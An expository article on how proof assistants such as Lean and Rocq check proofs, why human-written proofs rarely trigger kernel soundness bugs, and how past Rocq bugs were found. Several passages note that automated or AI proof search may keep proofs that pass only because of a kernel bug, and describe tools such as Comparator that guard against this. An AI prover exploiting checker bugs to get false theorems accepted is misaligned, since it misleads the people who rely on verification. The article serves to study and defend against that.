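# Human-written and machine-searched proofs as different inputs to proof checkers

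## What does a proof checker receive, and how can it be wrong?

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and checks that every proof obeys the rules of a fixed logic. Widely used ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and members of the HOL family such as HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. Mathematicians use them to check long arguments, and engineers use them to verify software. For example, the C compiler CompCert comes with a Rocq proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does.

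The kernel of such a system makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. Nearly everything else a user deals with belongs to the front end, including the parser, the elaborator (which fills in what the user left out) and the tactics (small programs that build pieces of proof). The front end is large and users extend it freely, while the kernel is supposed to stay small enough for a few people to read all of it. The front end passes the kernel a sequence of declarations, each of which is a definition, theorem or type.

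For decades, nearly every declaration a proof checker received came from a person. Programs that search for proofs now produce declarations too, and these need not resemble the ones people write. How far we can rely on a kernel's good record with human users when it checks these proofs depends on what the kernel has received so far and how it can fail.

### From two lines of Lean to a proof term

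*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write a Lean checker of their own, contains a small example that, lightly rewritten, looks like this:

```lean
def plusOne (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 1
theorem plusOne_is_succ (n : Nat) : plusOne n = n.succ := rfl
```

The first line defines a function that adds one to a natural number. The second contains the claim that for every `n` this function returns the successor of `n`, the next number up, with `rfl` as the proposed proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that a thing equals itself.

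Lean processes a file one command at a time. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree, and the elaborator expands abbreviations and translates the tree into Lean's core type theory, a much smaller language in which everything is explicit. The expression `x + 1` doesn't specify which addition is meant or on what kind of number, so the elaborator fills this in. `rfl` has two implicit arguments, a type and the thing that equals itself, and the elaborator finds both by matching against the statement. The result is roughly `fun (n : Nat) => @rfl Nat (plusOne n)`, a function that takes a number `n` and returns a proof that `plusOne n` equals `plusOne n`. This fully explicit object is the proof term.

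A user who writes `by rfl` instead calls a tactic, which inspects the goal and builds a term of the same sort. Other tactics can do far more and may call outside solvers. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that a tactic in Rocq outputs a term the user could have typed by hand, though tediously, and that the kernel checks this term whatever its origin. A tactic can therefore work in any way without adding to what one has to trust. The same is true of metaprograms, which are user code that runs inside the proof assistant and can build a declaration directly, without surface syntax. A kernel can therefore receive a much wider range of things than people type.

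The term counts as a proof because Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof of it as a member of that type, so checking a proof means checking its type. For every declaration, Lean's kernel checks that the name is new, that the declared type really is a type, and that no variable is left unbound. For a theorem, it also infers the type of the proof term and compares it with the type the user claimed. In the example, the inferred type is "for all `n`, `plusOne n = plusOne n`", while the claimed type is "for all `n`, `plusOne n = n.succ`". These types are written differently, and the kernel determines by computation whether they are equal.

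### What the kernel computes

Definitional equality is the kernel's built-in test of whether two expressions count as the same by computation. Here the kernel replaces `plusOne` with its definition, substitutes `n` for `x` and gets `n + 1`. It then uses the definition of addition to reduce that to the successor of `n + 0`, and then to the successor of `n`. The two types now match, so the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, the store of accepted declarations that later ones may cite by name.

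Lean's test does more than unfold definitions. It also treats as equal any two proofs of the same statement and any two records whose fields agree. For numbers written in digits, the kernel calls a fast arithmetic library instead of counting successors one by one, as the definition alone would require. Because unfolding everything would be too slow on real mathematics, the kernel also estimates which of two definitions to unfold first and stores comparisons that failed. The kernel's verdict depends on all of this code.

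An inductive type is defined by its constructors. The natural numbers have two, zero and successor, and every natural number comes from finitely many uses of them. The kernel derives a rule called a recursor from the constructors. For the natural numbers, the recursor takes a value for zero and a way of getting from the value for `n` to the value for `n + 1`, and returns a value for every number. When the values are numbers or lists, this is recursion, and when they are proofs, it is induction. Some definitions would make the logic inconsistent, so the kernel checks each one. For instance, a constructor may not take as its argument a function whose input is the type being defined. If a type is nested, such as a tree that consists of a character or an array of smaller trees, the kernel temporarily rewrites the definition as a group of ordinary inductive types, checks those, and translates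 the result back.

Types have types. `Nat` belongs to `Type`, which belongs to `Type 1`, which belongs to `Type 2`, and so on forever. These levels, called universes, exist because a type of all types that contained itself would allow a paradox related to Russell's, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. A definition can leave its level as a variable, so the kernel must be able to calculate with levels, for example to work out that the larger of `u` and `u + 1` is `u + 1`. Rocq users mostly see only `Type`, while the system tracks the arithmetic constraints on levels.

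Recursive functions are the remaining danger. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give the standard example. If a system let someone define `f(x) = 1 + f(x)`, then `f(0) = 1 + f(0)` would follow, although no number equals its own successor. Rocq's kernel allows recursive functions, so it must enforce a guard condition that requires each recursive call to be on a structurally smaller part of the argument. For example, a function applied to `n + 1` may call itself on `n`. Pennings (2025), in *Well-founded recursion in Rocq*, compares ways to define functions that terminate for less obvious reasons. Rocq also lets users turn the guard off. With it off, Monniaux and Boulmé need only a few lines to define a function that is declared to return a member of any chosen type but just calls itself on the same number, and to use it to obtain a proof of a contradiction.

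Lean's kernel has no syntactic check for termination, because the elaborator translates every recursive function into other forms, chiefly recursors, before the kernel receives it. If the translation goes wrong, the kernel should reject the resulting term.

### Small kernels and larger ones

The HOL systems use a different design. *HOL Light*, an overview of the system of that name, traces it to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and his assistants developed in the 1970s. A theorem is a value of a protected data type, and only the logic's rules of inference can create one. The programming language enforces this, so even an intricate tactic must call those rules to produce a theorem. The system checks each step as it runs, so it doesn't need to keep a proof term. Davis and Myreen put HOL Light's kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml, and they credit John Harrison, its developer, with a machine-checked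 proof of soundness properties for a model of it. HOL's logic has no hierarchy of universes for the kernel to check.

Lean and Rocq follow the de Bruijn criterion: produce a complete proof object by any means, then run a relatively simple checker over it. Their checkers do more per step than HOL's, though. A single `rfl` can trigger an enormous computation where a HOL user would have to generate a chain of inferences. This has the drawbacks described above, which have grown over time. Carneiro (2024) recounts in *Lean4Lean* that the Lean 4 kernel gained fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and direct access to record fields for performance, and that some soundness bugs came in along the way. Rocq's developers added a virtual machine and a native-code evaluator to their kernel, also for speed. Such a kernel is still tiny compared with its front end, but it has many more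 corner cases than one made of a handful of inference rules.

### Ways of being wrong

A soundness bug is a fault that makes the checker accept something that is not a valid proof. The extreme case is a proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof. `False` is the inductive type with no constructors, so its recursor has no cases to fill in and turns a member of `False` into a member of any type, and therefore into a proof of any statement. This is why people who suspect a soundness bug try to use it to prove `False`. Kiran Gopinathan did this in July 2026 with a fault in Lean's handling of nested types, according to the excerpts skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

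The opposite fault is incompleteness, where the checker refuses a valid proof. Some of this is deliberate. Carneiro's own checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested recursive calls of a certain kind, a limit that all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, stays within. Lean's definitional equality can also fail to be transitive, so the kernel may accept that `a` equals `b` and that `b` equals `c`, yet refuse that `a` equals `c`. Carefully crafted code can also make the type checker run forever. Lean's developers state in The Lean Language Reference that neither behavior affects soundness. Incompleteness can waste time, but it is easy to notice because the user gets an error for a proof they believe in. A soundness bug produces no error, so someone with a plausible theorem and an accepted proof has little reason to look further.

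The location of a fault matters as much as its direction. Davis and Myreen split trust in a prover into three claims, which are that the logic is consistent, that the source code is faithful to the logic, and that the runtime executes the source code correctly. A kernel bug makes the second claim false. The third is easy to forget, and it is hard to establish because the runtime is much larger than the kernel. They compare at most a few thousand lines of critical code in an LCF-style prover with 15 to 50 megabytes of source for a typical OCaml or Common Lisp system. For their own prover, Milawa, they built a Lisp runtime with 8,200 lines of verified machine code.

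Most front-end bugs do not affect soundness. If a broken tactic builds an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. Two kinds of bug are more serious. The elaborator may translate a statement into something the user did not mean, in which case the kernel correctly accepts a proof of the wrong theorem. The front end may also mishandle the environment and add a declaration the kernel has not checked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists parallel processing, the handling of imports, and metaprograms that deliberately bypass the check as possible causes. It recommends lean4checker, which replays the stored declarations through the kernel. Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. Readers must then trust the compiler too, and they can spot such a proof by the extra axiom it uses.

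### Second checkers and Comparator

Because the kernel's input is explicit, other people can write programs that check it again. For Lean, the tool lean4export writes declarations to a file in the kernel's own language, and any program that implements Lean's rules can read that file. The second program prints the statements it has checked, so a person can compare them with the originals instead of trusting the exporter. Independent checkers for Lean include nanoda, written in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean. Rocq has coqchk, which Monniaux and Boulmé describe as providing "some level of independent checking". By contrast, Lean's lean4checker reruns the same kernel, so it catches mishandled environments but not kernel bugs.

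With several independent checkers, a false proof has to get past all of them. How hard that is depends on how independently they were written. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, handles all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than Lean's official kernel. It closely mirrors the official C++ code, does the same things in the same order, and shares the data structure for expressions. Carneiro found that most peculiarities of one were present in the other. This similarity suits his aim of proving lean4lean correct and thereby learning about the original, but it makes lean4lean a weaker second opinion than a kernel designed from scratch.

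Even a perfect kernel does not protect against a submission that changes the meaning of the statement, for example by redefining a term deep in its dependencies. Comparator, a tool from the Lean developers, checks for such changes. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the person who wants a proof writes a trusted challenge file containing the theorem with its proof left blank, and the solver supplies a solution file. Comparator builds and exports both files inside a sandbox, confirms that every declaration used in the statement is identical in the two files, confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and replays the solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also turn on a second kernel, nanoda, so that a false proof would pass only if both kernels had bugs. By design, one gap remains when the challenge asks the solver to supply a definition, such as whether a conjecture is true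 or false. The solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself and prove the two equivalent in one trivial step, so a person still has to check the answer.

The Lean Language Reference calls Comparator the gold standard and reserves it for possibly malicious proofs. It also treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever their origin or purpose.

### Trigger sets and input distributions

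Whether anyone runs into a soundness bug depends partly on the bug and partly on who is using the checker. A bug's trigger set is the set of inputs that the checker wrongly accepts because of the bug. An input distribution is how often each kind of declaration reaches the checker from a given source.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a kernel's fast routine for comparing numerals compared only the last 64 binary digits. It would treat 2⁶⁴ and 0 as equal and accept `rfl` as a proof of `2^64 = 0`. It would also accept infinitely many other false equations of the same kind, such as `2^64 + 1 = 1`. Yet topologists could formalize their subject for twenty years, send the kernel a million declarations with no numeral above 100, and never trigger the bug. A program that proves facts about processor arithmetic, and tries `rfl` on each intermediate goal it generates, true or false, might trigger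 it within an afternoon. The topologists' clean record is evidence only about numerals up to 100, and the program uses much larger ones.

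## What keeps human-written proofs on well-tested paths?

The topologists in the numeral example stayed below 100 because their subject didn't require larger numerals. Much of the restraint in human proofs is similarly unplanned, and it leaves parts of the kernel unused. Most of the rest comes from software and project rules.

### What the front end will not send

Most authors never build a declaration by hand, so the kernel receives from them only what the front end can produce. Change #14582 in Lean 4.34.0, which came out in September 2026, closed a gap that lay entirely outside that range. It concerns inductive types with parameters, such as this tree, which stores a value at each node:

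```lean
inductive Tree (α : Type) where
  | node : α → List (Tree α) → Tree α
```

The parameter `α` stays the same throughout the declaration, so the type may appear inside it only as `Tree α`. A constructor that mentions `Tree (α × α)`, a tree of pairs, breaks this rule. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel could miss such an occurrence in two places. The first was in a term that computation discards, such as the argument of a function that always returns `Nat`. The second was among the arguments of a nested type. The kernel dropped those arguments when it rewrote the nested type as a group of ordinary types, so it checked only that they were well-typed.

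The front end already enforced the rule, so the inductive types people typed into Lean over the years could not have exposed the gap. Only a metaprogram that called `addDecl`, the function that hands a finished declaration to the kernel, could get a type that broke the rule through. The malformed type behind a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in 2026 also came from a metaprogram. Lean's developers say that the three soundness bugs they fixed in the same release also require deliberately constructed input, and that ordinary source code does not trigger them.

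The front end also settles many details that authors might otherwise vary. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps which declarations cite which in a February 2026 snapshot of Mathlib, covering 308,129 declarations and about 8.4 million links between them. The elaborator had inserted 74.2 per cent of those links while working out what the notation meant. So two mathematicians who both write `a + 0` about the same kind of number send the kernel the same expression, even if their habits are very different.

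This protection depends on the front end working correctly. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a Rocq forum thread, one contributor warns that a sufficiently strange term can trigger undefined behavior in the pretyper, Rocq's counterpart of the elaborator. The pretyper doesn't check proofs, but it shares memory with the kernel, so a buffer overflow there can corrupt the kernel's state. Another contributor expects coqchk, which runs separately and loads no plugins, to be safe from this. The first is less sure, because coqchk shares a lot of code with the pretyper. People rarely write terms that strange, so ordinary use provides little evidence about which of them is right.

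### A few tactics, a few lemmas

Human-written proofs are repetitive. Li and colleagues found 79,910 Mathlib proofs that use tactics, with 325,454 steps in total. Three tactics account for 38.5 per cent of the steps. They are `rw`, which rewrites the goal with a known equation, `simp`, which simplifies it with a large stock of equations, and `exact`, which supplies a finished term. The top ten account for 67 per cent. The study counts 7,053 distinct tactics, which is probably too many, since it took the names from printed proof text and likely picked up some strings that aren't tactics. Such errors would understate the leading tactics' share.

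These figures describe what people type, while the kernel checks the resulting terms. But each tactic produces a characteristic pattern in the term it builds. `rw` usually wraps the rest of the proof in `Eq.mpr`, a lemma that turns a proof of the rewritten goal into a proof of the original one. Li and colleagues count 62,942 declarations that cite `Eq.mpr`, or about one in five. `Eq.trans`, which chains two equations together, has 58,686 citations, and `of_eq_true`, with which `simp` often finishes, has 48,801. The type of real numbers has 26,637, and the Chinese Remainder Theorem is not in the top 100. The median declaration has one citation.

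The same study gives an example of how similar the resulting terms can be. One theorem in Lean's library states that `a + (b + c) = b + (a + c)` for natural numbers, and another that `a + b + c = a + c + b`. Their proofs use the same eight declarations: two facts about addition, three about equality, and three that connect the `+` sign to the natural numbers. Checking one proof therefore tests most of what checking the other would test in the kernel.

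Tactics are only part of the explanation, because 55.1 per cent of the theorems in the study's source-level count have proofs written directly as terms. Many of these proofs are probably short applications of an existing lemma, with the elaborator filling in the rest.

Metaprograms also add to the repetition in the human-written library. Mathlib contributors prove many theorems about multiplication and mark them `to_additive`, which tells a metaprogram to generate the corresponding theorems about addition. The originals and their copies together make up roughly 11.6 per cent of the library. Because the copies are nearly identical to terms the kernel has just accepted, they stay on well-tested paths even though a metaprogram generated them.

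Li and colleagues also measured the height of definitions, a quantity closer to the kernel's own work. Lean stores a height with each ordinary definition, which is roughly the number of layers of other definitions that the kernel may have to unfold. Among 53,962 such definitions in Mathlib, the median height is 7, nine in ten are below 23, and the maximum is 60. The ten highest all belong to measure theory.

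The published figures for inductive types are much less detailed. Mathlib has 3,813 of these types, which make up 1.2 per cent of its declarations, and 4,755 constructors. The average is about 1.25 constructors per type, so most types must have just one. These are probably records without recursion, such as the definition of a ring. There seems to be no published count of how many types are nested, or how many are mutual, meaning that they are declared together and refer to one another. Lean keeps this information for every inductive type, so a short script could count them. Without that count, we don't know how often Mathlib has made the kernel carry out the rewriting step that #14582 concerns.

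### How predictable are human proofs?

The tactic counts come from one library. Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour (2018) looked more broadly in *On the Naturalness of Proofs*, testing how well a statistical model could guess the next token of a proof (a word, name or symbol). One of their two collections was source files from 17 active Rocq projects on GitHub, with 9.8 million tokens in 3,589 files. The other was processed traces from HOL Light's kernel, with about 108 million tokens. These traces record primitive inference steps and contain no tactics.

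They trained on part of each collection, tested on the rest, and reported the average surprise per token in bits. At one bit, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half, and at three bits, one eighth. The simplest model used only the last few tokens. A second version also stored sequences from the current file, and a third model was a recurrent neural network.

| Model | Rocq: bits per token | Rocq: first guess correct | HOL Light: bits per token | HOL Light: first guess correct |
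|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding tokens only | 3.52 | 55.7% | 2.49 | 55.5% |
| With memory of the file | 2.28 | 70.2% | 1.28 | 78.8% |
| Neural network | 3.03 | 56.6% | 1.72 | 68.6% |

Simple models of this kind usually need 6 to 8 bits per token for natural languages. The Rocq figure of 3.52 is about what they need for Java.

A small vocabulary explains part of this predictability. The Rocq files contain fewer than 38,000 distinct tokens, whereas an earlier Java collection of 16 million tokens had around 200,000. The HOL Light traces have only 1,837, largely because tracing discards variable names. But tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of a thousand would still take about 10 bits each to encode, so most of the predictability must come from their order. When Hellendoorn and colleagues tried a memory that stored just single tokens, the surprise fell only to 2.41 bits, against 1.28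 with sequences. So stretches of argument recur within a file, along with the names.

The HOL Light traces matter most here because they are much closer than tactic scripts to what a kernel handles. Hellendoorn and colleagues caution against comparing HOL Light with Rocq, since the vocabularies and the amount of training text differ so much. The Rocq result is also limited because the researchers split the files at random. A test file usually had other files from the same project in the training set, so a proof from an unfamiliar project would probably look less predictable.

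A collection can be very predictable on average and still contain a few very odd declarations, and a soundness bug may depend on just one in a million. Predictable text can also lead to unusual computation. In the invented numeral example, `2^64 = 0` looks much like thousands of harmless lines of arithmetic. So the study is good evidence that human authors repeat themselves, but weaker evidence that they never write anything in a trigger set.

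### House rules

Part of this uniformity is deliberate. Mathlib accepts a contribution only after human review, and automatic tools called linters check the code against its conventions. Many of these conventions concern names and layout, while others restrict the kinds of proof allowed in the library. One linter flags `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running compiled code.

The effect shows in Mathlib's axioms. Li and colleagues report that the library rests on exactly three: that logically equivalent statements are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for quotients, which are types made by treating related elements as the same. These do not include the extra axiom that marks a reliance on compiled code. The first is used directly by 23,226 declarations, compared with 169 for the axiom of choice and 73 for the rule for quotients.

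Other rules steer authors toward the same lemmas. Lean 4.34.0, for example, renamed the lemma `if_pos` to `ite_eq_left`. The old name still works but triggers a warning that gives the new one, and linters can now include a one-click fix with a warning. Lean's developers and Mathlib's maintainers do this to keep a huge body of code readable and easy to change. These rules also narrow what reaches the kernel, but only as a side effect, and nobody has designed them to cover the kernel's weak spots.

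CompCert's developers are similarly cautious about axioms. Rocq lets a user declare as an axiom that an external function exists and has a stated property. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example of how easily this goes wrong: someone who means to assume a natural number less than 10 but types `n < 0` has assumed a contradiction. They advise against axioms that carry logical claims about external code. CompCert has none, and the only one they found in a fork of CompCert is plainly satisfiable. CompCert adds just three axioms to Rocq's logic, all well studied, and metatheoretical arguments have shown them to be jointly consistent.

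### Slow proofs and strange ones

People also usually look for another way to prove a result after waiting ten minutes for a proof step, and they tend to be suspicious of their own proofs that work for no visible reason. These reactions have nothing to do with soundness, but they remove unusual inputs before anyone publishes them.

Lean's kernel used to be slow at computing with the basic functions for "and", "or" and "not", because of the way their definitions used pattern matching. The automated tactic `grind` therefore had its own copies of the three functions, in a form the kernel could reduce quickly, until Lean 4.34.0 changed the originals. The workaround was sensible, but each one like it also means that the slow path is used less. If the slow path had also been giving a wrong answer, the copies would have made the error harder to find.

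The size of human proofs suggests a similar limit. Half of Mathlib's tactic proofs have at most two steps, 68.7 per cent have at most three, and the longest has 173. The median theorem's proof cites 21 other declarations, and the maximum is 522. Li and colleagues attribute this maximum to the amount of complexity a person can handle, and contrast it with the number of citations a declaration can receive, which reaches 89,936. A short script can still produce a large term, since one call to `simp` can generate a long chain of equations, but the short scripts suggest that authors break a hard argument into lemmas well before it becomes enormous.

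Research on ordinary programming supports the idea that difficulty makes people stick to familiar forms. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that code is more repetitive than natural language, even without brackets, semicolons and other syntactic markers. The researchers suspect this is partly because code is hard to read and write. To test the idea, they examined English that takes more effort, including legal texts, NASA directives and writing by English learners, and found it more predictable than ordinary English but less predictable than code.

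That could still mean there are few ways to write a given program. To test this, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues rewrote existing code into other forms with the same meaning in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), and scored all the versions with a language model trained on separate code. Programmers had tended to use the version the model rated as more probable, so they were choosing it over real alternatives. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, human subjects also showed a preference among equivalent forms. Both studies concern program code, and applying them to proofs is an inference. It seems safe for tactic scripts, which are programs that the proof assistant runs, but it is less safe for proof terms, which authors seldom look at.

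Buggy code tends to be less predictable than correct code, so Hellendoorn and colleagues suggest that an editor could alert authors when a proof script starts to deviate from the usual patterns. This assumes that authors want to know when something is odd.

### Good faith

The most explicit argument for trusting a human development despite kernel bugs rests on that assumption. Rocq's developers keep a list of critical bugs, and for each one they estimate whether someone could exploit it by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé start from this distinction when they ask whether such bugs threaten CompCert.

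Monniaux and Boulmé first set aside deliberate exploitation, arguing that CompCert's designers would not write code meant to trigger a Rocq bug and prove something false about their own compiler. A harmful accident would have to meet several conditions at once. The designers would have to trigger a bug without noticing, and the offending passage would have to look innocent enough to survive inspection of the source. The resulting false theorem would have to justify an incorrect optimization that goes wrong only in very specific cases, since otherwise testing would catch it. Monniaux and Boulmé judge this combination "highly unlikely".

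CompCert mostly stays on well-tested paths. Its proofs never switch off Rocq's guard condition, which coqchk can confirm. They make only a few direct calls to the virtual machine that speeds up Rocq's kernel, and none to the native-code evaluator. Both evaluators have had critical bugs. One old bug let users prove `False` with an inductive type that had more than 255 constructors, which is hard to do by accident in a way that matters. Still, Monniaux and Boulmé note that tactics may call the fast evaluators behind the scenes, so CompCert's developers don't choose every computation the kernel performs.

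The argument assumes both that the author is honest and that the conditions for a kernel bug to let a false theorem through are independent, so that the chance of all of them holding together is far smaller than the chance of any one. Independence is a reasonable assumption if nothing in the way the proof was produced favors the combination. Honest authors start from a theorem they have reasons to believe and look for a proof of it, and a kernel bug influences neither step. Someone who wanted to prove the false theorem would deliberately make all the conditions hold together. A program that tries many candidates and keeps whatever the kernel accepts has no intentions, but it keeps proofs that pass because of a bug along with valid ones. Good faith therefore can't justify multiplying the small chances for such a program, and that step needs a separate justification.

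The argument also depends on its other safeguards: people read CompCert's source and test the compiler. A theorem in pure mathematics usually can't be tested this way, since nobody can run it and see it fail.

### Other communities, other paths

Human authors don't all use a kernel in the same way, even within Mathlib. Li and colleagues compared the mix of tactics in different fields, using a measure that is 0 for identical mixes and rises as they diverge. The difference is 0.052 between algebra and linear algebra, and 0.180 between category theory and measure theory. Proofs in category theory rely on `simp` and other automation, while those in measure theory rely on chains of intermediate lemmas. The ten definitions with the greatest heights all come from measure theory, so most of the very deep unfolding that the kernel does in Mathlib comes from the work of one group of authors.

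Universe levels are another case. An author who works with numbers and finite sets seldom thinks about levels, and the kernel's arithmetic on them is trivial. Category theorists often state definitions for categories of any size, using several level variables, so the kernel has to compare much more complicated expressions. Their part of Mathlib is unusually self-contained, with 97.4 per cent of the 42,094 declarations in its category theory namespace falling into a single cluster of the dependency network. If category theorists stopped using some feature of universe levels, the rest of the library might not use it enough to make up for the lost testing.

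Rocq has a module system that lets a user write a development against an interface and supply the implementation later. Lean's kernel has nothing similar, so Lean's record is not evidence about such code. Some Rocq projects use modules heavily and others barely use them. The contributor to the forum thread who warned about the pretyper says that modules have had a large share of Rocq's bugs. He adds that most of the bugs people associate with the fast evaluators involved primitive types, the built-in numbers and similar data that Rocq handles with special code. He doesn't say how many people use either feature. Modules may account for so many bugs because fewer authors use them, because the code is intrinsically harder, or because their users are good at finding faults.

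Rocq users commonly run `Print Assumptions` to list the axioms behind a theorem, but the same contributor says it can be unreliable when modules are involved, and he recommends coqchk instead. A project that uses modules and checks its axioms only with `Print Assumptions` therefore relies on a part of the kernel with a poor history and loses some of the check's protection.

Sometimes a single project accounts for almost all use of a path. CompCert depends on Rocq's extractor, which is not part of the kernel and translates Rocq programs into OCaml so that they can run outside the proof assistant. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert miscompile a program. But they observe that CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses the extractor, and they conclude that the extractor has not been thoroughly tested.

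## How were soundness bugs found before AI provers?

Faults in rarely used kernel code can go unnoticed for years. The public list of critical bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq), *critical-bugs.md*, records how some of them were found. It covers stable releases since version 8.0. The edition released with version 8.20 in 2024 lists 55 bugs, six of them still open at the time. Most are soundness bugs in the kernel. The rest concern coqchk, the command `Print Assumptions`, or library axioms that contradicted the logic.

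Each entry has the same fields. `component` is the part of the system at fault, `introduced` is the version or code change that brought the bug in, and `found by` is the person credited with finding it. `exploit` points to a file that uses the bug, often to prove `False`, and `risk` is the developers' estimate of the chance of triggering the bug by accident. Other fields list the affected releases and any affected versions of coqchk.

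The entry "missing lift in checking guard" is typical. Rocq's kernel refers to a variable by a number that counts outward through the enclosing functions. In `fun n => fun m => n`, the final `n` is variable 2, and an `m` in the same place would be variable 1. When the kernel moves an expression inside one more function, it has to add one to every number that points outside the expression, an adjustment called a lift. The guard check was missing a lift, so the kernel could mistake one variable for another and approve a function that never terminates. Bruno Barras found and fixed the bug in December 2008. The developers think it had been there since version 5.10, and they call it "unprobable by chance". Three other entries describe mistakes with the same numbering.

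### Code written for speed

Conversion machines, the evaluators used to check definitional equality, account for 19 of the 49 fixed bugs. Rocq has an ordinary evaluator, a virtual machine and a native-code evaluator, and 15 of the 19 bugs affect only the last two, which are faster. Universes account for seven bugs, the basic typing rules for six, library axioms for six, modules for five, and a faster representation of record fields for three. The remaining three concern side effects of tactics, unsafe settings that Rocq failed to report, and the reading of compiled files.

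Two of the arithmetic bugs first shipped in version 8.10. Heavy use of the BigNums library exposed one of them quickly but not the other. The first made long multiplication wrong on 32-bit machines. The developers rate it critical because it made every computation there with BigN, the library's type for very large natural numbers, wrong. It affected three patch releases. The second made an operation called `addmuldiv` wrong for large shifts. The developers think someone could hit this one by chance, "though not in BigNums". It was still present in version 8.19, when Martin Karup Jensen found it.

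### What the developers meant by risk

The risk field is free text, so any tally of it involves some judgment.

| What the developers wrote | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a question mark | 14 | a wrong rule for taking apart members of an inductive type |
| Unlikely by chance or by mistake | 8 | "unrealistic to be exploited by chance" |
| Low, none or unlikely for another reason | 8 | a bug that needs specific plugin code |
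| Depends on a feature, a setting or an extra check | 15 | no risk without primitive arrays, certain with them |
| Medium or higher, or possible by accident | 10 | "could be exploited by mistake" |

The developers left the field empty or unresolved for a quarter of the bugs. For the rest, their opinions were mostly about what proof authors were likely to write. In version 8.10, for example, the kernel simplified the universe level `Set+2` to `Set+1`, a different level. The developers considered this unlikely to matter for anyone who types ordinary Rocq commands, because the front end rewrites levels so that `+2` doesn't appear. They saw a mild risk from plugins, which can pass a level directly to the kernel. At least eight other bugs seem to require a plugin, an unsafe tactic or a hand-altered compiled file.

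So "unlikely by chance" is an estimate of how often people using the normal front end would trigger a bug, not of how many inputs could trigger it. The estimate could be right for every user the developers had in mind and badly wrong for a program that builds its own declarations.

### How long bugs lasted

Several bugs survived many years of daily use. On 23 May 2006, a change to Rocq introduced an error in the rule that decides what kinds of result one may build by taking apart a member of an inductive type. Maxime Dénès found the error, and the fix is dated 24 January 2014, seven years and eight months later. The missing lift lasted longer, since version 5.10 dates from the mid-1990s. Dénès also found an error in the guard check for definitions of infinite objects such as streams. It was introduced between versions 6.3.1 and 7.0, and he fixed it in April 2014.

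One of the longest-lived bugs was in Rocq's module system. Rocq doesn't allow certain inductive types to be taken apart to produce ordinary data, because that would make the logic inconsistent. When the kernel compared a module with its interface, it ignored whether a type had this restriction. The bug probably dates from version 7.4, released in 2003, and Rocq's developers fixed it about 19 years later in 8.15.1, released in 2022. Pierre-Marie Pédrot found it in a kernel that many people had used and read in the meantime. But the exploit needs an unusual setting in the interface, and coqchk catches it.

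Some long-lived bugs did not depend on obscure inputs. From version 8.5 to 8.16.0, the native-code evaluator compared the wrong parts of two function types. The entry for this bug lists its risk as "systematic". The bug survived through twelve release series, probably because few proofs used this evaluator to compare function types and only installations with native computation turned on were affected.

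Other serious faults lasted weeks or months. Version 8.13.0 had a fault in the virtual machine's floating-point operations that could let a proof run arbitrary code, and 8.13.1 fixed it. A similar fault in arrays lasted until 8.13.2. The developers note that the floating-point fault usually breaks the program's control flow, so anyone who triggered it would notice.

These durations cover only bugs that someone has found. Two of the six open bugs, both memory errors in the fast evaluators, date back to version 8.1, and their final lifetimes aren't known yet.

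### Users or experts?

The `found by` field names Gaëtan Gilbert in 13 entries, Dénès and Pédrot in nine each, and Guillaume Melquiond in eight. All four have worked on Rocq itself, and at least one of them appears in 36 of the 55 entries. In 47 entries, at least one finder also fixed bugs recorded in the same list or reviewed changes to versions 9.0 to 9.2. Even the finders in the other eight include Georges Gonthier, who formalized the Four Colour Theorem in Rocq, and Carneiro, the developer of lean4lean, who found that coqchk didn't check the contents of compiled files carefully enough when it loaded them.

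The field credits whoever recognized the soundness bug, but someone else may have seen the first symptom. Matthieu Sozeau found a gap in the guard check by analyzing a bug report, and the developers describe that gap as the consequence of a bug someone encountered by chance. Dénès based two of his entries on existing bug reports. Pédrot found a fault in version 8.10.0 while investigating comparisons that the kernel unexpectedly rejected. The announcement of Coq 8.19.1 links an inconsistency to a report of a failed assertion, a kind of crash.

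Ordinary users helped find soundness bugs, mostly by reporting crashes or input that the checker refused. An expert then worked out that the same fault could also make the kernel accept something false. This route works only when a bug causes a visible symptom on inputs close to those that trigger it.

The issue numbers also suggest that experts found bugs when they went looking for them. GitHub numbers issues in order, and the list refers to numbers up to 19402. Six entries fall between 16645 and 16957, two of them with consecutive numbers, so these bugs were reported close together even though they had first appeared in five different versions, from 8.1 to 8.13. Four more entries fall between 7609 and 7723. Daily use would be unlikely to produce such clusters, but a few people reading the same code, or prompted by each other's discoveries, easily could.

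The tally by component has a similar weakness. All eight of Melquiond's entries concern the evaluators, so conversion machines may top the list partly because he and a few others examined them closely.

### Honest proofs that met a bug

According to one entry, Enrico Tassi found the bug by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, the large Rocq library associated with Gonthier's formalizations. When the kernel checks that a module fits its interface, this check may require one universe level to lie below another. Rocq enforced this constraint in the current file but did not write it to the compiled `.vo` file that later files load.

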